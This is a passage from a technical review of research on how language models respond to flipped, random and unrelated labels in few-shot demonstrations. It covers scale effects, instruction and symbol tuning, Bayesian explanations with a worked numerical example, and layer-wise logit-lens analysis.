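Flipped labels contradict a model's prior knowledge, while abstract labels only keep that knowledge from helping. Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of label in "Larger language models do in-context learning differently", using seven tasks and five model families. The families were OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on code), and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, so a two-class prompt had 32.

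In their flipped-label test, Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. They used six two-class tasks for most models but left out RTE for PaLM because the RTE prompts were too long. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. In most model families, the smaller models' accuracy barely changed and often did not drop below 50%. GPT-3 fell to chance at every size but not clearly below it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

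Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels were "foo" and "bar". On RTE with 8 demonstrations per class, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models performed at about chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above chance. Easier tasks did not require such a large model, and even small models could beat guessing on the film reviews. The largest Codex model did about as well with other unrelated labels (digits, letters or names of fruit) as with "foo" and "bar".

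Flipped labels were nearly always harder to follow than unrelated ones, and the difference was largest in mid-sized models. In the most extreme case, the InstructGPT model text-curie-001 scored 94% on film reviews with the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar", but its agreement with flipped labels was up to 74 points lower, or about 20%. The model could evidently learn a rule from 32 demonstrations, but it did not apply the reversed rule when the label names contradicted it. Words around the examples can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the neutral markers "Input" and "Output" with words that hinted at the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model got worse at using unrelated labels, while the largest hardly changed.

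### Why the more capable model scores worse

To score far below chance, a model has to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and learn from the demonstrations that the labels are reversed. If text-davinci-002 reversed every answer, it would score 9.7%. By the formula given earlier for reversed answers, its actual score of 22.5% corresponds to reversing about 84% of them. This is an estimate, because it combines several tasks and assumes that every answer was one of the two labels.

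A weak model's accuracy cannot fall as far, even if the model follows the flipped labels perfectly. This affects the comparison with GPT-3, whose largest model reached only chance on two of the tasks with correct labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored over 80%. A GPT-3 score near 50% on those tasks with flipped labels is therefore not evidence that the model resisted them. Comparing the share of reversed answers would be fairer than comparing accuracy.

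The argument about scale is also partly circular. Wei and colleagues count the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters as "small" because it behaves like the small models. They also did not know the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models and had to assume an order. PaLM provides the cleanest evidence, since its three versions had the same training data and differ only in size. Its larger versions, too, lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew.

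The exception to this pattern is a dataset that involves separating subjective from objective sentences, on which models of every size lost accuracy under flipped labels. Wei and colleagues found no reason for this. The prior may be weaker here because training text uses "positive" and "negative" for opinions far more often than for sorting sentences into subjective and objective ones. If so, the size a model needs to follow flipped labels depends on how strongly it associates the label names with the classes.

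Whether 22.5% is a bad result depends on what the prompt's writer wanted. Wei and colleagues' prompts contained no instruction, only 32 consistent examples of a reversed rule. A person asked to continue such a list would reasonably reverse the next label too, and by that standard the ideal score is 0%. Reversed or unusual labels also have legitimate uses. A clinic may file a bad test result under "positive", and a model that always treated the word as good news would be useless there.

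Following flipped labels is a failure when the labels are mistakes and the user wants the true answer, as in Halawi and colleagues' case of a model that continues faulty code. If the prompt doesn't state a purpose, the model may have no way to tell a mistake from a redefinition. But if the prompt asks for the sentiment of a review and the examples reverse it, the examples conflict with the request, and copying them is harder to defend. Accuracy against the true labels measures how strongly the demonstrations influence the answer, not whether the model should have followed them.

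### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks written as instructions, made PaLM much less likely to follow flipped labels. When Wei and colleagues flipped every label, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no model of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, fell below chance. Every Flan-PaLM model also scored higher than the PaLM model of the same size on each dataset in this test.

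Flan-PaLM was generally better with unrelated labels as well. The 8-billion-parameter version beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points on average, although it was 23 points worse at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Instruction tuning seems to improve learning from the demonstrations when the label names have no meaning, and to strengthen the prior when they do. A plausible reason is that the labels in the tuning tasks had their ordinary meanings. The instruction and label names already defined each task, so the training put little pressure on the model to learn from how inputs were paired with labels, and none to follow pairings that contradicted the labels' meanings.

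The effect on PaLM may not hold for all instruction tuning. The paper's best example of flipping, text-davinci-002, had itself been trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether this training was the only difference between the two. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* makes a closer comparison, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. With eight inverted demonstrations, the tuned version was more accurate on six of eight datasets. Its average accuracy was 52.8%, against 47.2% for the base model. With correct demonstrations, both had averaged between 79% and 80%. Tuning protected accuracy here too, but far less than it did in PaLM.

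Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, largely undid the effect with another short round of training. They took 22 language datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the label names with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000. Each training prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, and the model could learn what the task was only from how they paired inputs with labels. A thousand training steps took 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest Flan-PaLM model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest.

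They then tested the models on eleven datasets that neither round of tuning had used, with four demonstrations per class. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4% in the first two columns of results. The last column covers only the two-class tasks.

| Flan-PaLM size | Ordinary labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions | Change with flipped labels |
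|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 44.2 → 52.8 | +26.5 points |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 | +33.7 points |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 58.1 → 63.6 | +34.0 points |

The last column scores answers against the flipped labels, so a gain means the model followed the demonstrations more often. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept giving the true labels. Afterwards, they averaged about chance, although they clearly beat it on three datasets. They also followed flipped labels at least about as often as the original PaLM models did, even though they had seen no flipped labels during symbol tuning.

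When the flipped labels are mistakes, these gains are largely losses of accuracy against the true labels. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's score on ordinary prompts by 6.3 points, which Wei, Hou and colleagues think may come from overfitting that overrode its prior knowledge. Instruction tuning protected Flan-PaLM from wrong labels, while symbol tuning made it better at adopting new meanings for labels, so the two suit different purposes.

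*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) later tested fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, on a reversed task. The model had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Demonstrations alone gave very poor results. Fine-tuning on the task did much better, especially when the prompt still included demonstrations.

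### Small models follow flipped labels too

Kossen and colleagues dispute both of Wei and colleagues' main claims, that small models do not change their predictions under flipped labels and that large models can override their priors. They tested flipped labels on the same models and prompt lengths as random labels, and scored predictions against the flipped labels. Given enough demonstrations, models predicted the flipped labels significantly better than guessing, including models with 7 billion parameters. But even the largest models remained less certain of flipped labels than of ordinary ones.

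Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, calculated from the probabilities p that the model gives to each label:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The table shows how much average entropy increases at the longest prompt length when the demonstrations have flipped labels instead of correct ones. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it splits the probability evenly. The maximum is 0.69 for two-class tasks and 1.39 for news topics, which have four classes.

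| Task | LLaMa-2 7B | LLaMa-2 13B | LLaMa-2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| News topics | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The increase of 0.52 on the film reviews is large. Even if the 7-billion-parameter model had been completely certain with correct labels, its average entropy with flipped labels would equal that of a split of about 78% to 22%. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 model handled flipped reviews much more like ordinary ones, which agrees with Wei and colleagues. But on the other three tasks, the increase is larger in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones, so the table doesn't show that larger models generally overcome their priors more fully.

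In all of these models, the differences are smaller for classifying sentences as subjective or objective than for classifying film reviews. This supports the explanation suggested above for Wei and colleagues' exception, that models learn these flipped labels more easily because they have a weaker preference to overcome. Kossen and colleagues also tried "A" and "B" as labels. Models learned these more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, and did equally well whichever class each letter stood for.

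Kossen and colleagues base their argument that the prior has a permanent effect on the curves levelling off before the gap closes. The gap alone would not prove this, because any learner that starts with a contrary belief will be less certain for a while. The researchers could not extend the curves because the longest prompts already filled the models' input limit. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped when there were few demonstrations but did not improve predictions at the end of the curves. The results are good evidence that these 2023 models have a lasting preference, within the prompt lengths they could take.

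Prompt length may explain part of the disagreement about small models. Wei and colleagues used at most 32 demonstrations in two-class tasks, while Kossen and colleagues used up to 140 film reviews. The studies also used different models, and later tests suggest that this difference matters more. The table below shows results from *Semantic Anchors* (2025) for film reviews, as percent accuracy against the true labels.

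| Model | 8 correct | 1 inverted | 2 inverted | 4 inverted | 8 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
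| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The base Llama model flips many of its labels, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels". After eight demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 37.4%, which corresponds to reversing about 65% of its answers. The prompt explicitly asked for each review's sentiment, so the model followed the examples instead of the instruction. Size does not predict the outcome in this group. Among the Gemma models, the one with 4 billion parameters changed least, and those with 1 billion and 12 billion both lost more accuracy.

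The "semantic override rate" of zero can't support the subtitle either, since it is zero by definition. The paper's introduction describes the same rate as the share of answers that are correct under the inverted mapping. By that description, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these reviews would be 52.6%. The experiment also stopped at eight demonstrations, when accuracy was still falling. The base Llama model lost 29 points between four and eight, so these results don't show how accurate any of the models would have been with more demonstrations.

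Wrong demonstrations can help when the model misunderstands the question without them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly identified duplicate questions 40.6% of the time with no demonstrations, 71.6% with eight demonstrations with flipped labels, and 78.4% with correct demonstrations. Most of the improvement on this task therefore did not depend on correct labels, as Pan and colleagues' account of task recognition would predict.

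Very small models can also follow examples over their prior knowledge if the false pattern is simple enough. In Liu's experiment with a single repeated label, the test items belonged to the other class, so scores could fall far below 50%. Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters got none of the items right, compared with 53% when the labels varied. Repeating one label is easier than sorting reviews correctly and then reversing the result. A failure to follow flipped labels may therefore come more from the difficulty of the reversed rule than from the strength of the prior.

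*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tested flipped labels on seven models with about 1 billion parameters, including state-space models and hybrids. When answers were scored against the flipped labels, demonstrations improved every model's score, and the transformers gained most as the number of demonstrations grew. The paper concludes that all the models learned the new associations, but a model's score can improve without this learning. For example, a model that classifies 70% of texts correctly in a two-class task without demonstrations would score 30% against flipped labels. If the demonstrations only made it guess at random, its score would rise to about 50%. The results do show that flipped labels affect the answers of small models of every design tested, which contradicts the idea that small models ignore them.

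### Evidence from the newest models

No one seems to have published a flipped-label test on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Recent tests mostly use small open models, and the closest evidence from larger or newer systems concerns related but different conflicts.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) compared demonstrations that reversed the sentiment labels of financial news with demonstrations meant to make a model take on a persona. The model needed substantially more examples to reverse the labels than to adopt a persona. How easily demonstrations change a model's behaviour therefore depends on the behaviour, so a result from sentiment labels may not apply to other kinds of bad example.

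*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested the vision-language models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on pictures altered so that the usual answer was wrong. The demonstrations contradicted the models' prior but were correct. With up to 16 demonstrations, the models gave much more probability to the correct answers for altered pictures, and their probabilities for real pictures hardly changed. The models could check the answers against the picture, and the demonstrations encouraged them to do so. They can't check flipped labels this way, because nothing in a favourable review supports the label "negative".

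*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against habits from training. The models tested include Claude 4 Opus in reasoning mode, a frontier model at the time. It divided a description of a travel plan into segments despite being told not to. When every option in a question was wrong, it recognised this but still chose the closest one. These failures show that even a capable model can follow a strong prior over a direct instruction. However, they involve single instructions without demonstrations, so they don't show whether a current frontier model would reverse its labels after 32 consistent examples, as text-davinci-002 mostly did.

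## How wrong examples add up: number, order and Bayesian inference

The harm from wrong labels depends on how many demonstrations are mislabeled and where they appear in the prompt. A common explanation is that a model treats each demonstration as evidence about which task produced the prompt. If so, the evidence from wrong examples adds up, and enough of it will outweigh what the model learned in training. Experiments broadly confirm that the harm grows with the number of wrong examples, but they also show that order matters, which the simplest form of the explanation rules out.

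### Inferring the task behind a prompt

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that the sentences of a document usually follow a common pattern. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers this pattern, which they call a concept, can predict the next word better. It can use a few-shot prompt in the same way, by inferring the concept its examples share. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples share the concept of going from name to nationality.

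Their formula for the prediction is:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model computes the probability of an answer under each concept, weights it by the concept's probability given the prompt, and sums over all concepts. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(concept | prompt) is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. A concept that was common in training starts with a large weight, and each example raises or lowers it.

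With n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one changes roughly as exp(n × r), where r is the average log ratio of their probabilities per example. If r is negative, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answer then approaches the best answer under the prompt's own concept. The proof requires the examples to distinguish that concept from its rivals by more than the error caused by the prompt's odd format. For example, a prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which ordinary biographies don't do.

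The theorem measures error against the rule in the prompt, so a model that learns to reverse sentiment labels would count as a success. In their main experiments, which did not involve wrong labels, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text that mixed five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts that were not in the training text. By this account, a model can learn flipped labels only if it gives some probability to a similar task after training.

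A Stanford AI Lab post connects the Bayesian framework with Min and colleagues' random-label experiments. The inputs, label names and format are evidence about the task even when the labels are wrong, but only the pairing of reviews with labels can distinguish sentiment analysis from the same task with flipped labels.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are assumed. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three possible tasks. The familiar task gives a review its correct label with probability 0.9, and the flipped task with probability 0.1. In the third task the labels are random, so the probability is 0.5. Before any examples, the familiar task is 1,000 times as probable as either of the others.

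A wrong label has probability 0.1 under the familiar task and 0.9 under the flipped one, so each wrong example multiplies the odds of the flipped task relative to the familiar task by 9. For the noise task, the odds are multiplied by 5. The table scales the weights so that the familiar task stays at 1,000.

| Wrong examples | Familiar task | Flipped task | Noise task | Probability of the correct label for the next review |
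|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 89% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 81 | 25 | 83% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 125 | 56% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6,561 | 625 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 59,049 | 3,125 | 13% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 43,046,721 | 390,625 | 10% |

The last column is the weighted average of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. With four wrong examples, it is (1,000 × 0.9 + 6,561 × 0.1 + 625 × 0.5) / 8,186, or 0.23. Two wrong examples have little visible effect, but the fourth reverses the answer.

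A much stronger prior would delay this only slightly. If the odds started at a million to one in favor of the familiar task, the flipped task would overtake it after seven examples instead of four. The strength of the evidence in each label matters more. Suppose the model is so poor at judging reviews that the familiar task gives the correct label with probability 0.6 and the flipped task with probability 0.4. Each wrong label then multiplies the odds in favor of the flipped task by only 1.5, and it takes 18 examples to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. Such weak evidence may be part of the reason some small models keep following the familiar task when the labels are flipped.

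When half of the labels in a prompt are wrong, each pair of one correct and one wrong example leaves the odds between the familiar and flipped tasks unchanged. The noise task becomes more likely relative to both, by an average factor of 0.5/0.3 per example. At 14 examples it becomes more probable than the familiar task, since (0.5/0.3)¹⁴ is about 1,276. The probability of the correct label has then fallen to 68%, and it approaches 50% as the prompt gets longer. It never drops below 50%, because the noise task makes both labels equally likely, so the model's answer doesn't change.

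In this example, the answer reverses only when wrong labels outnumber correct ones by at least four. In a two-class task, that happens in about 23% of draws with 16 random labels and about 38% with 100. An ideal learner of this kind would therefore lose accuracy as random-label prompts got longer, even though half the labels are correct on average.

### Does the harm grow with the number of examples?

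The worked example predicts that consistently wrong labels do more harm as their number grows, until the flipped task has nearly all the weight. Most of the results above fit this prediction. For example, GPT-J copied false labels more often as prompts included more of them, and Kossen and colleagues found that random labels did more harm in longer prompts.

The shape of the decline fits less well. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, inverted labels reduced the base Llama 3.1 8B model's accuracy on film reviews more gradually than the sudden reversal in the table would suggest. However, an average over many reviews and prompts could hide sudden reversals, because the odds would differ from case to case. The model also did better with two inverted examples than with one, which is inconsistent with the worked example. A prompt with one example shows only one label, so the model's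 preference for that label could explain the lower score.

A more serious mismatch is that the ideal learner in the table ends up as confident in the flipped labels as it would be in correct ones, while Kossen and colleagues' models remained less certain of flipped labels even in the longest prompts. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that training text contains no clean example of flipped sentiment, and that the closest available concept is a less reliable rule. That would explain the gap, but only after the fact, and the account can fit almost any curve if its starting odds and reliabilities can be chosen freely.

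### Wrong labels that help before they hurt

The worked example has a fixed list of tasks, so the model can only change how much weight each one gets. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, let the tasks themselves change too. In their mathematical model, each training task is a linear function, which multiplies the input by a set of coefficients, and similar tasks form groups. Demonstrations have two effects on the prediction:

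1. Re-weighting gives more weight to the groups that best match the demonstrations.
2. Shifting moves the coefficients of every group toward the rule in the demonstrations.

When the tasks within a group are very similar, re-weighting dominates with few examples and the model retrieves a familiar task, which corresponds to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. With many examples, shifting dominates and the model learns the rule in the prompt, even if no training task had exactly that rule.

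Now suppose that the prompt's labels come from a biased rule that is still closer to the familiar task than to any other. The first few examples help the model find the familiar task, so its error on that task falls. Further examples pull it toward the biased rule, and the error rises again. Lin and Lee derive an upper limit on the error that, over a certain range of k, has this form:

error < D × min(1, c × k²) + terms that shrink as k grows

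Here k is the number of examples, c is a constant, and D increases with the squared distance between the biased rule and the familiar one. Lin and Lee call the resulting pattern bounded efficacy because biased labels help only up to a point.

They tested this with GPT-4, using examples from a biased version of addition. They report one error rate against ordinary addition and another against the biased rule. Subtracting each from 100% gives the share of answers that matched that rule. The last column assumes that the two rules never give the same answer.

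| Biased examples | Ordinary addition | Biased rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

Two biased examples raised the share of correct sums from 25% to 66%. GPT-4 could clearly add, so it probably scored low without examples because it had not identified the task. The biased examples showed it the task before they taught it the false rule. An experiment with only two examples would therefore suggest that wrong answers help, while one with only 16 would suggest that they hurt.

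Lin and Lee suggest that Min and colleagues saw little harm from random labels because they used too few examples. Lin and Lee repeated the experiment with more than 32 examples, using models that accept longer prompts. The error rate began to rise after far fewer examples with random labels than with true ones. Prompt length can't be the whole explanation, though, since Yoo and colleagues found large losses for GPT-J with only 16 demonstrations.

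The theorem for biased labels also doesn't cover fully flipped ones, because it assumes that the rule in the prompt is closer to the familiar task than to any other. Reversing every coefficient gives the rule furthest from the familiar task. A flipped-label prompt can still help at first if the inputs and format identify the task, as the duplicate-question results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suggest, but the closeness of the rules wouldn't explain that benefit. Lin and Lee also list as limits of their framework that real language tasks are not linear and that the theory doesn't include random errors in the prompt's labels.

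By the same mathematics, even correct examples can lower accuracy at first. If the inputs in a prompt resemble those of a different task, a few examples can lead the model to retrieve that task, and its error rises until it has enough examples to learn the right rule. Lin and Lee connect this to GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. A small drop in accuracy after one or two wrong examples is therefore not necessarily due to their labels.

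### Why larger models may take in more noise

Larger models tend to lose more accuracy when labels are flipped, although the measured effect varies across model families. In the Bayesian account, this is probably because a more capable model gets more evidence from each label. Another explanation is that larger models use more features of the input, including unimportant ones, and so take in more noise, as Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*

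Their first analysis concerns a very simple transformer with one attention layer that learns to predict numbers. Its size is r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. The best small model keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. A larger model adds less important directions. When the labels in the prompt contain random noise, the error is approximately:

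error ≈ B + (1/M) × [(r + 1)S + rB + rσ²]

M is the number of demonstrations, σ² is the noise variance, S is the strength of the useful signal in the main directions, and B is the strength of the signal that the model misses. A larger model misses less signal, so B falls, but its r is higher, so the noise term rσ²/M rises. With 16 demonstrations and a noise variance of 1, noise adds 0.25 to the error when r = 4 and adds 1 when r = 16. If the small model already covers every useful direction, a larger model only adds error.

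A second analysis uses a nonlinear task and measures model size by the number of attention heads. With eight features, two of them important, the smaller model has half the expected squared noise of the larger one.

Shi and colleagues then tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. The larger models did better with correct labels but lost more accuracy as more labels were flipped. The small models' accuracy stayed roughly level and was seldom worse than guessing. Models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern, at least as strongly.

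They also added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured attention in the last layer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the original review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both sentences. This is consistent with larger models using more of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the extra attention caused the wrong answers.

The theory explains scattered errors better than consistent ones. Its noise term is divided by M, so more examples reduce the damage. This works because random errors in opposite directions cancel out, but flipped labels all point the same way and don't cancel. In the first analysis, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing every label reverses the prediction at every model size. The simple transformer has no prior that connects the word "positive" with favourable reviews, so it can't explain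 why small language models often keep giving the true label when every demonstration contradicts it.

Larger models lose accuracy when some labels are wrong, perhaps because they take in more noise. Noise can't explain scores far below chance, such as the largest InstructGPT model's score in Wei and colleagues' experiment, because a model needs to learn the false rule to score that low.

### Later examples count for more

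The order of the examples is a better test than the size of the loss, because the prediction about order doesn't depend on the assumed odds or reliabilities. In the worked example, only the numbers of correct and wrong labels matter, so four correct and four wrong examples leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 in any order.

Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the labelling rule partway through the prompt. They compared three arrangements:

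- N examples with correct labels, then N with flipped labels
- N examples with flipped labels, then N with correct labels
- correct and flipped labels in alternation

After 2N examples, each prompt contains equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, so a learner that ignores order would make the same predictions in all three cases. Kossen and colleagues tested combinations of models and tasks where the models had learned flipped labels well, and the predictions differed significantly in almost all of them. Models leaned toward whichever kind of label came last, and their predictions began to shift as soon as the labeling rule changed.

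This effect differs from the bias that Zhao and colleagues found toward whichever label appears near the end of a prompt. Here the last examples can include both "positive" and "negative", and the way they pair reviews with labels influences the model. A few wrong examples just before the question can therefore do more harm than one would expect from the total number of wrong labels. Kossen and colleagues point out a similar risk for developers who use a prompt to control a model's behaviour, since a user's later input could easily override that prompt.

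The result rules out a learner that assumes the task is fixed for the whole prompt, but a Bayesian learner can allow the task to change. In another illustration with assumed numbers, a learner starts with equal odds on the familiar and flipped tasks, which have the same reliabilities as before, and allows a 5% chance that the task changes after each example. After four correct examples and then four flipped ones, it gives the flipped task a probability of about 94% for the next question. If the flipped examples come first, the probability is about 6%. A learner that assumed a fixed task would give 50% in both cases.

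Ordinary text changes subject, so training could plausibly lead a model to favour recent evidence. Order also mattered in the small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text. They tested sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. A change of rule cannot account for this variation, because all the examples in a set came from the same concept.

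### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the hypothesis without using wrong labels. They studied exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. For such data a Bayesian learner must have the martingale property. In symbols, with Z₁ to Zₙ as the data so far, it requires for every k that:

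p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

The learner must make the same prediction for the next patient as for any later one, so it cannot change its average prediction by inventing patients and treating them as data.

For example, suppose that 7 of 10 patients have recovered. A Bayesian learner that initially treats every recovery rate as equally likely gives the next patient a 2/3 chance of recovery. If it invents an eleventh patient's outcome by sampling from this prediction, its forecast for the twelfth is 9/13 if the eleventh recovers and 8/13 otherwise. The average forecast is (2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 2/3, the same as before, as it should be, because the invented outcome adds no information about the recovery rate.

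Falck and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three artificial experiments where they knew how the data was generated. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and warn against using these models where the order of the data should not matter.

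The evidence is strong against a learner that treats examples as exchangeable, like the one in the worked example. It doesn't rule out all Bayesian inference, because a Bayesian learner that expects the rule to change would also fail the test. Most of the experiments used sequences of outcomes without inputs, so they provide little evidence about how fast wrong labels add up in a classification prompt.

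Experiments in smaller, controlled settings give more support to the Bayesian account. Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, studied transformers on families of mathematical functions. They found evidence that high-capacity transformers closely imitated the Bayesian answer where it could be calculated. The transformers could also generalise to kinds of function missing from their training, but there they departed from the Bayesian predictor. Flipped labels may be a similar case for a language model, since its training text probably contains few tasks with reversed label names.

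How closely a language model follows Bayesian inference may also vary from task to task. *AutoElicit* (2024) checks this for each task by approximating the internal model behind the language model's predictions and comparing its state before and after the demonstrations. This is more useful than a general answer for someone who wants to know how many wrong examples a particular prompt can tolerate.

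Researchers have continued to use the Bayesian account as an approximation since Falck and colleagues' tests. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* extends it to practical, large-scale settings and to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity. The paper found that reversed sentiment labels took more examples than a persona. In Bayesian terms, the reversed labels could have started with longer odds against them, or each example could have supplied weaker evidence. The number of examples needed can't by itself show which explanation is right.

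## Better answers at middle layers, worse answers at the end

When the labels in a prompt are wrong, the middle layers of a language model often favour the true label more than its final layer does. Halawi and colleagues found this pattern in all eleven models they examined and called it overthinking, which here does not mean overlong written reasoning. They conjectured that a model given wrong examples knows the right answer but gives the wrong one. The pattern is clear in GPT-J but much weaker in some of the other models, and it shows less about what a model knows than the conjecture suggests.

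### Eleven models and fifteen tasks

Eight of the models were only pretrained: GPT-J, GPT2-XL, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. The other three were instruction-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, inference between sentences, and topics. In a toy task called Unnatural, the models had to sort words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals.

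For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, each with its own demonstrations and its own permutation of the labels. Each prompt had up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text. The researchers then looked for the point in the network where the accuracy gap appears.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Their tool was the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final decoding step to a vector from a middle layer. In a model with L layers, the ordinary scores for the next token, called logits, are:

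logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

Here h_L is the vector at the last position after the last layer, LayerNorm is the final rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens uses the vector from layer ℓ instead:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The experimenter then compares the scores of the task's labels and marks the result against the true label.

h_L equals h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, so using h_ℓ is the same as setting the output of every later layer to zero. "Reading layer 16" therefore means the same thing as "removing the layers after 16". Engineers also call this early exit when they use it to save computing time.

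An answer can change between layers. Suppose a review is favourable and, ignoring the rescaling, the score for "Positive" is 1.2 higher than the score for "Negative" after layer 16. Between these two labels, the softmax function gives "Positive" a probability of 77%. If the later layers lower its lead by 2.0, "Positive" ends 0.8 behind and its probability drops to 31%.

Such a reading compares only the labels with each other. In a middle layer, "Positive" and "Negative" may both have only a very small share of the probability over the whole vocabulary. Halawi and colleagues also tracked the total probability of the labels, and the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect demonstrations appeared and grew as this total rose. A middle-layer "answer" therefore means only that one label is more probable than another, and the model might not write either word if it stopped at that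 layer.

### Critical layers

In the early layers, accuracy is similar whether the demonstrations are correct or wrong. After a certain point, accuracy tends to keep rising with correct labels but declines with permuted or random ones. Halawi and colleagues call this point the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it lies between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They place it at layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B, layers 13 to 17 in Llama 2 7B, and layers 10 to 13 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX.

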